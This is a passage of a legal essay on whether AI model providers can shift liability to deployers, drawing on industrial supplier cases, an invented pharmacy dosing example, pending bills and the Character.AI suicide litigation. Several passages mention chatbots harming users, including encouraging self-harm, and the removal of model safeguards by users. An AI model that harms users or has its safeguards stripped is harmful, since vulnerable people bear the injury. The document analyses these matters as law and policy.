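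If nobody could have known of a danger, the provider usually has no duty to warn and so needs no defense. But providers cannot treat everything a model does as unforeseeable. Geistfeld argues that a developer needs to foresee only the general kinds of risk, not the details. When a danger comes from a combination the deployer assembled, the deployer is usually better placed than the provider to find it.

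### How information degrades along the chain

Hopkins and colleagues studied what happens when companies pass technical information to one another. They imagined an employer that must explain why its hiring software rejected someone, although the software relies on other companies' models that the employer cannot inspect. Each company estimates how small changes to its model's input would alter the output, and the employer combines the estimates. Every estimate contains some error. For a simple chain of *d* models, they proved that the expected error in the final explanation is at most

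C^(d−1) × E + D × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2))

where E is the error at the start of the chain, and C and D are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If C were 2, D were 1 and the chain had four models, the limit would be eight times the starting error plus seven. When C is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

They then ran simulations with small neural networks trained on artificial data. In each of 50 trials, they compared 100 combined explanations with explanations computed with access to the whole system. The two generally differed more as chains became longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more to reverse the decision.

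These results concern explanations of individual decisions, so they matter little for ordinary warnings. A deployer can copy a stated error rate without making it less accurate. The results matter more for a deployer trying to find out why its own product fails.

Their second theorem is more relevant to model cards. It concerns a provider that trains a model to meet a fairness standard and a deployer that then fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning can undo the fairness property, though doing so somewhat hinders the deployer's other goals. If error rates behave similarly, the figure on a model card may be wrong for the deployer's version. In that case the deployer, rather than the provider, should know the true rate, since only the deployer can test the version it made.

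### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

Suppose a provider's tests show that its model gets 2 percent of children's medicine doses wrong, usually by misplacing a decimal point. A pharmacy chain uses the model to draft 10,000 sets of dosing instructions a month, which pharmacists check before parents receive them. If pharmacists catch 95 percent of the roughly 200 errors each month, about ten reach parents, and one of those poisons a child. This example is invented, and the outcomes below are predictions based on the industrial cases.

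If the provider tells the pharmacy how often the model gets doses wrong and what the errors look like, and recommends checking every dose with a separate calculator, the pharmacy knows the particular danger, how severe it is and how to avoid it. This disclosure resembles the detailed warning that Union Carbide gave its customer in *Adams*. It establishes that the pharmacy knew of the danger, but the provider must still show that relying on the pharmacy was reasonable.

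The provider discloses only that the model "may make mistakes", which is as vague as the label on the flint bags in *Humble*. Pharmacists know that a tenfold overdose can kill, but not that this model tends to make tenfold dosing errors, or how often.

The provider could argue that a pharmacy should test a dosing tool before using it for children, and that even a modest test would have revealed the problem. The majority's "should have been aware" test in *Webb* allows this argument. Under Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye's stricter version, the provider would lose, since it neither gave a specific warning nor knew that the pharmacy was aware of the problem. Her version seems better suited to this case because the provider already had the figure and could easily have shared it.

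The provider discloses the 2 percent error rate, then releases an update that raises it to 6 percent without notice. The model now makes 600 errors a month, and if the pharmacists still catch 95 percent, 30 reach parents instead of 10. The old warning is now misleading, because the pharmacy planned its checks around it. Hopkins and colleagues note that an upstream update can make downstream products behave unexpectedly, and that the downstream company may be unable to reverse the effect.

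The premise that the pharmacy knows of the risk probably fails from the day of the update, unless the pharmacy noticed the change or should have. If the provider never retested the model, a court would ask whether the provider should have known of the higher rate. The industrial cases offer little help because a tank of solvent stays the same after delivery. The provider's continuing control over the model also bears on whether it could reasonably rely on the pharmacy to warn others.

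### The RISE Act

A bill in Congress would address some of these problems by making disclosure a condition of legal protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, as S. 2081 in June 2025. It would give AI developers immunity from civil liability for errors their product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Like the learned-intermediary rule for drugs, it depends on a trained person standing between the product and the person at risk.

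A learned professional must be an individual with specialized training and a license or similar authorization, who owes clients a duty of care and uses independent judgment when working with AI. The pharmacists in the example would probably qualify. A chatbot that sent doses straight to parents would fall outside the bill, as would most deployers' products for the general public. The pharmacists' status might also be disputed if they approved every draft without reading it, because they would hardly be using independent judgment.

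To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them up to date. One is a model card covering training data sources, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations. The other is a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behavior and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses. A notice saying only that the product may make mistakes would not meet these requirements.

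The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that the missing update causes. In the pharmacy example, a child injured 40 days after the unannounced release could sue if proper notice would have prevented the injury. A child injured on day ten, while the pharmacy was still using the wrong error rate, might be unable to sue unless the developer had been reckless or a court found that it had already breached its separate duty to maintain the documents continuously.

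The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and the bill preserves state-law claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. Otherwise the bill goes well beyond the industrial defenses, which mostly answer claims about warnings. It covers civil liability for errors generally, apparently including claims that a safer design would have prevented the injury. An injured client might then have a claim only against the professional. The duty to update begins when the developer *discovers* a failure, which adds to Ramakrishnan's worry that developers have reason not to look for failures.

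According to the bill's findings, many AI systems reveal too little for professionals to judge when to use them. This weakens any claim that professional users already know enough, and it explains why the bill requires so much disclosure. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on June 12, 2025, and Congress has not enacted it. The bill's effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

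## Whether an AI provider can reasonably rely on the deployer

A deployer that knows about a danger may still fail to warn anyone, so the provider must also show that it reasonably relied on the deployer. That depends on how much contact the provider keeps with its model after the sale, and so does whether the provider could have warned end users itself.

### What the provider can see and change

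A company that sells a model through an API runs the model every time a user sends a request, such as a pharmacist asking for a dose, whereas a sand supplier loses contact with its product once the buyer has emptied the rail car. Ramakrishnan writes that the provider can therefore use software and staff to look for suspicious requests, verify a customer's age or profession before unlocking certain features, change the model, and cut a customer off. He calls these protections "decidedly imperfect", but silica suppliers had no comparable ones.

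Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download, copy and alter them. Users with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards. The provider cannot recall the copies, so if it later finds a flaw, it can only publish a warning or a new version.

| | Sand by rail car | Model through an API | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
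| Where the product is during use | The buyer's plant | The provider's machines | Machines the deployer chooses |
| What the supplier can observe | Little, unless it visits | Requests and answers, within any privacy promises | Nothing, unless someone reports it |
| Fixing a danger found later | It can only warn the buyer | It can change the model for every customer | It can publish a new version, which deployers may ignore |
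| Dealing with a careless buyer | It can refuse the next delivery | It can cut off access | It cannot take the model back |
| Reaching the end user | Rarely possible | Through the model's answers, if the deployer displays them in full | Through behavior trained in before release, which deployers can remove |

Most of Judge Kiser's reasons for excusing the sand suppliers in *Goodbar* apply only weakly to an API provider. An API provider doesn't need to track a changing workforce, because the model can include a warning in its answer. Kiser's worry about confusion has more force, since an app may combine several companies' models, and a user who gets a separate warning about each may ignore them all.

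Access to the deployer's traffic can also hurt the provider's case, because it may reveal that warnings are not reaching users. Suppose a pharmacy promised that pharmacists would check every dose, but its instructions to the model show that answers go straight to parents. If anyone at the provider reads those instructions, continuing to rely on the promise looks unreasonable. If the instructions are logged but no one reads them, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable provider would have looked.

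### The provider's replies

A provider could point out that the deployer controls the interface. The deployer's software receives the model's answer and may shorten it, strip out a warning, or store it in a database that no patient sees. But the provider can require deployers to display certain warnings as a condition of access, and can test the finished app to see whether they appear. It can also change what the model does. Ramakrishnan gives the example of directing a user at risk of suicide to mental health services.

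Privacy is a harder problem, because a provider that has promised a hospital not to read or keep patients' messages can't search them for signs of danger. Courts should be slow to penalize a provider for a promise that protects patients. But the promise limits only what the provider learns, so the provider can still tell the hospital about a newly discovered fault or put a warning in the model's answer.

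The provider's best argument is that it doesn't know every setting in which its model is used. The same paragraph about poisons could be dangerous in a homework app and useful in a novelist's writing tool. If every answer carried every warning that might matter somewhere, users would soon stop reading the warnings. The Supreme Court had a similar concern in *DeVries* when it refused to make manufacturers warn about every foreseeable combination of products. A provider can ask customers what they are building, but it can't know each business as well as the business does. Relying on the deployer therefore seems reasonable for dangers that arise from the deployer's setting, but it is much harder to defend for a fault that the provider can see recurring across many customers.

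A downloadable model looks more like sand, because the provider has lost contact with it. But a sand supplier has to ship its product for it to be of any use, whereas a model provider can choose whether to give up control. A plaintiff could argue that choosing to give up control was careless. Good reasons for open release include letting outside researchers study the weights and limiting the power that a few large companies gain over the technology. A court would have to weigh these reasons against the risks of the particular model.

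Ramakrishnan also points out that a provider worried about lawsuits has some reason to release its model for download, which is riskier than offering it through an API. An API can keep logs that help the victim of a cyberattack prove which model the attacker used, but that proof may not exist for a downloaded model. A defense that rewarded providers for losing contact would add to this incentive.

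### Google and Character.AI

Some providers help to build the product as well as supplying the model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (May 2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered when such help could make an upstream company liable. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

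According to her complaint, the founders of Character Technologies developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in November 2021 to start the company. Google later supplied it with cloud computing. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal licensing its model to Google, and Google rehired the founders.

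Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. Google replied that the app contained none of Google's proprietary parts and that Google had not substantially participated in any integration. The court applied both routes to liability under the component-parts doctrine, which are a defective part and substantial participation in integrating the part.

The court agreed with Google that Garcia had not alleged that Google supplied a component if she meant only that the app used technology *similar* to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. It compared this with an earlier case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name company's label, which did not make the brand-name company a component supplier. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the underlying model "was invented and initially built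 at Google".

On integration, she alleged that the product could not have existed without Google's cloud services and specialized chips. She also alleged that the model's humanlike manner made the app defective, because it led her son to read too much into what the chatbots wrote. The court found these allegations sufficient. It contrasted them with a case in which a seat maker had designed seats with the carmaker but hadn't substantially participated in the car's design.

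That contrast is not very convincing. Every AI product needs computing power, much as it needs electricity, and a company that helps design a car seat seems more involved in the car than a company that rents out computers is in an app. A later court could reasonably require more involvement. There would be little dispute that an ordinary API provider supplied a part, so the parties would argue about whether the part was defective or how much the provider helped build the product. The question of how much it helped creates some tension with the reliance defense, because a provider that sends engineers to help a hospital use its model safely has better grounds for trusting the hospital but also gives a plaintiff evidence that it helped build the product.

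The court also let Garcia proceed on a claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and to show this, she pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its models. It also requires substantial assistance, which routine business services don't provide. The court reasoned that Google's services were not routine because they were available only to "highly sophisticated parties" and tailored to Character Technologies' needs, so the buyer's sophistication counted against the supplier. A standard API open to any business would look more routine.

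The court decided all of this on the pleadings, so it had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true and asked only whether they could support her claims. The order doesn't discuss a sophisticated-user, bulk-supplier or intermediary defense. The court did allow her failure-to-warn claim to continue, on the basis that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

No jury heard the case. In January 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the two companies had agreed in principle to settle several suits. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen it.

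### Claims that a warning does not answer

Many claims would survive even a complete warning to the deployer. Under the California design-defect jury instruction that Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. The buyer's knowledge isn't among the listed factors. A provider that told the pharmacy everything about its model's decimal errors could still face a claim that it should have made the model use a calculator.

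Design claims fit AI models imperfectly. Engineers write a model's standing instructions, and a plaintiff can criticize those like any other design choice. But an automated training process, not an engineer, sets each of the model's weights. If a model has a hidden tendency that better testing would have revealed, Ramakrishnan thinks it is clearer to ask whether the company tested carefully enough. The same goes for a company whose staff fail to review suspicious activity that its software has flagged. These are negligence claims about testing and monitoring, and telling the deployer about a danger doesn't excuse a provider from doing either.

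Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves much as a criminal would, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the injured person should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The case could go ahead even if the developer had made full disclosure to the deployer.

Products liability can also help a provider because it generally covers only products that a company has sold or commercially distributed. If a thief steals a model from badly protected servers, or the company uses an unreleased model as its own sales agent, there has been no sale. Ramakrishnan argues that only negligence would apply in those cases, and almost certainly also when a company releases weights without a commercial motive. A provider that gave its model away could still argue under section 388 that it reasonably relied on an informed deployer, because that section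 is a negligence rule.

Fine-tuning can shift responsibility toward the deployer. If a pharmacy fine-tunes a sound model on faulty records and the model starts recommending wrong doses, the defect arose after the provider supplied the model. Responsibility is less clear if the deployer fine-tunes through the provider's API. This can also remove safeguards, but the provider may be able to detect the removal and suspend access. A plaintiff could then blame the deployer for creating the danger and the provider for failing to stop it.

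### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI, according to Ramakrishnan. She favors putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. On this view, a company that has to pay for injuries will prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate.

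Suppose a provider could correct a dosing fault for $500,000, while each pharmacy using the model could catch the errors with a $5,000 checking tool. If 400 pharmacies use the model, their tools would cost $2 million, so the provider should fix the fault. If only 20 use it, the tools would cost $100,000, and the pharmacies should buy them. Sharkey's approach can therefore place responsibility on either side, but it suggests that a provider's responsibility should grow with the number of customers who share a fault. In the bulk-supplier cases, by contrast, courts treated a large and varied market as a reason to excuse the supplier.

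Businesses often try to divide liability by contract. A pharmacy may agree to indemnify the provider, meaning to reimburse it for any damages it has to pay. The agreement binds only those two companies, so a poisoned child can still sue the provider, which must then try to recover the money from the pharmacy. If the child wins $3 million and the pharmacy has only $200,000, the provider bears the other $2.8 million.

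A contract clause requiring the deployer to warn its users can still help show that the provider actually relied on the deployer to warn them, which Special Electric could not prove in *Webb*. It is weaker evidence that the reliance was reasonable, especially if the provider never checked or had reason to think the deployer was ignoring the clause.

### Laws that would narrow the defenses

Some proposed laws would keep more responsibility with the provider, which they call the developer. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, Alex Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would treat the most capable general-purpose models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer only by proving that someone else altered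 the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count, nor would a change if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. A company that publishes a model's weights could therefore remain responsible after users remove the safeguards.

Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct caused the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could collect the full amount from any of them. The companies could then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm, but agreements to indemnify the developer would be void. Tsalidis justifies this by arguing that developers use contracts to push liability onto businesses that have limited ability to test the model.

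Under the bill, a model could also be defective if a company failed to give warnings adequate for distributors, deployers and end users to avoid a known or knowable risk. The intermediary defenses might survive, because courts would still apply their state's existing law on warnings, and a provider could argue that an informed deployer was the right channel to end users. Plaintiffs would have a good reply, since the bill lists end users as well as deployers.

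Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue AI developers over unsafe designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Courts would judge a warning partly by what an ordinary user knows. A developer would not have to warn of an obvious risk, but courts would presume that no risk is obvious to a user under 18. The bill contains no intermediary defense. A provider might argue that the ordinary user of an API is a trained programmer, but that description would not fit a child using the finished app.

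Under the sophisticated-user and bulk-supplier defenses, the upstream supplier may avoid liability and leave the buyer to pay. The AI LEAD Act would often do the reverse. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge would have to dismiss the deployer on request, unless the deployer had substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If the developer is insolvent or cannot be brought into court, the deployer could be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement from it. The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability through contracts with deployers. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

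The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, and member states must apply it through national law by December 9, 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). When a manufacturer builds another company's defective component into a product, an injured person can seek compensation from both companies (preamble, Council of the European Union, 2024). Courts judge a product by the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider therefore has little room to rely on what it told the deployer.

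Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. If an update from the manufacturer substantially modifies the product and makes it defective, the manufacturer can't argue in its defense that the defect appeared after the sale. A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can itself become liable as a manufacturer.

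### The case against wide developer liability

One serious objection to making providers pay for every harm their models help to cause is that they might withdraw from medicine or other valuable but risky fields. A general-purpose model can benefit many people who never pay the provider, such as patients whose doctors use it to catch a mistake, so the provider would bear all the costs of harm but receive only part of the benefit. This is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a court can take those wider benefits into account.

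He also argues that strict liability may discourage care when a potential disaster would bankrupt the company. Suppose a provider with $5 billion in assets could take precautions that would reduce a possible disaster's damage from $50 billion to $20 billion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either case, so it would gain nothing financially from the precautions. Under negligence, it could avoid liability, and therefore bankruptcy, by taking reasonable care.

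Strict products liability can also apply to people who had little power to prevent the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a flawed model and uses it in a small public app. Because everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable, the hobbyist might have to pay for a flaw the developer created.

These arguments count against strict or unlimited liability, but they give much less support to a defense that protects a careless provider merely because its customer was sophisticated. Ramakrishnan does not think liability alone is enough. He wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.
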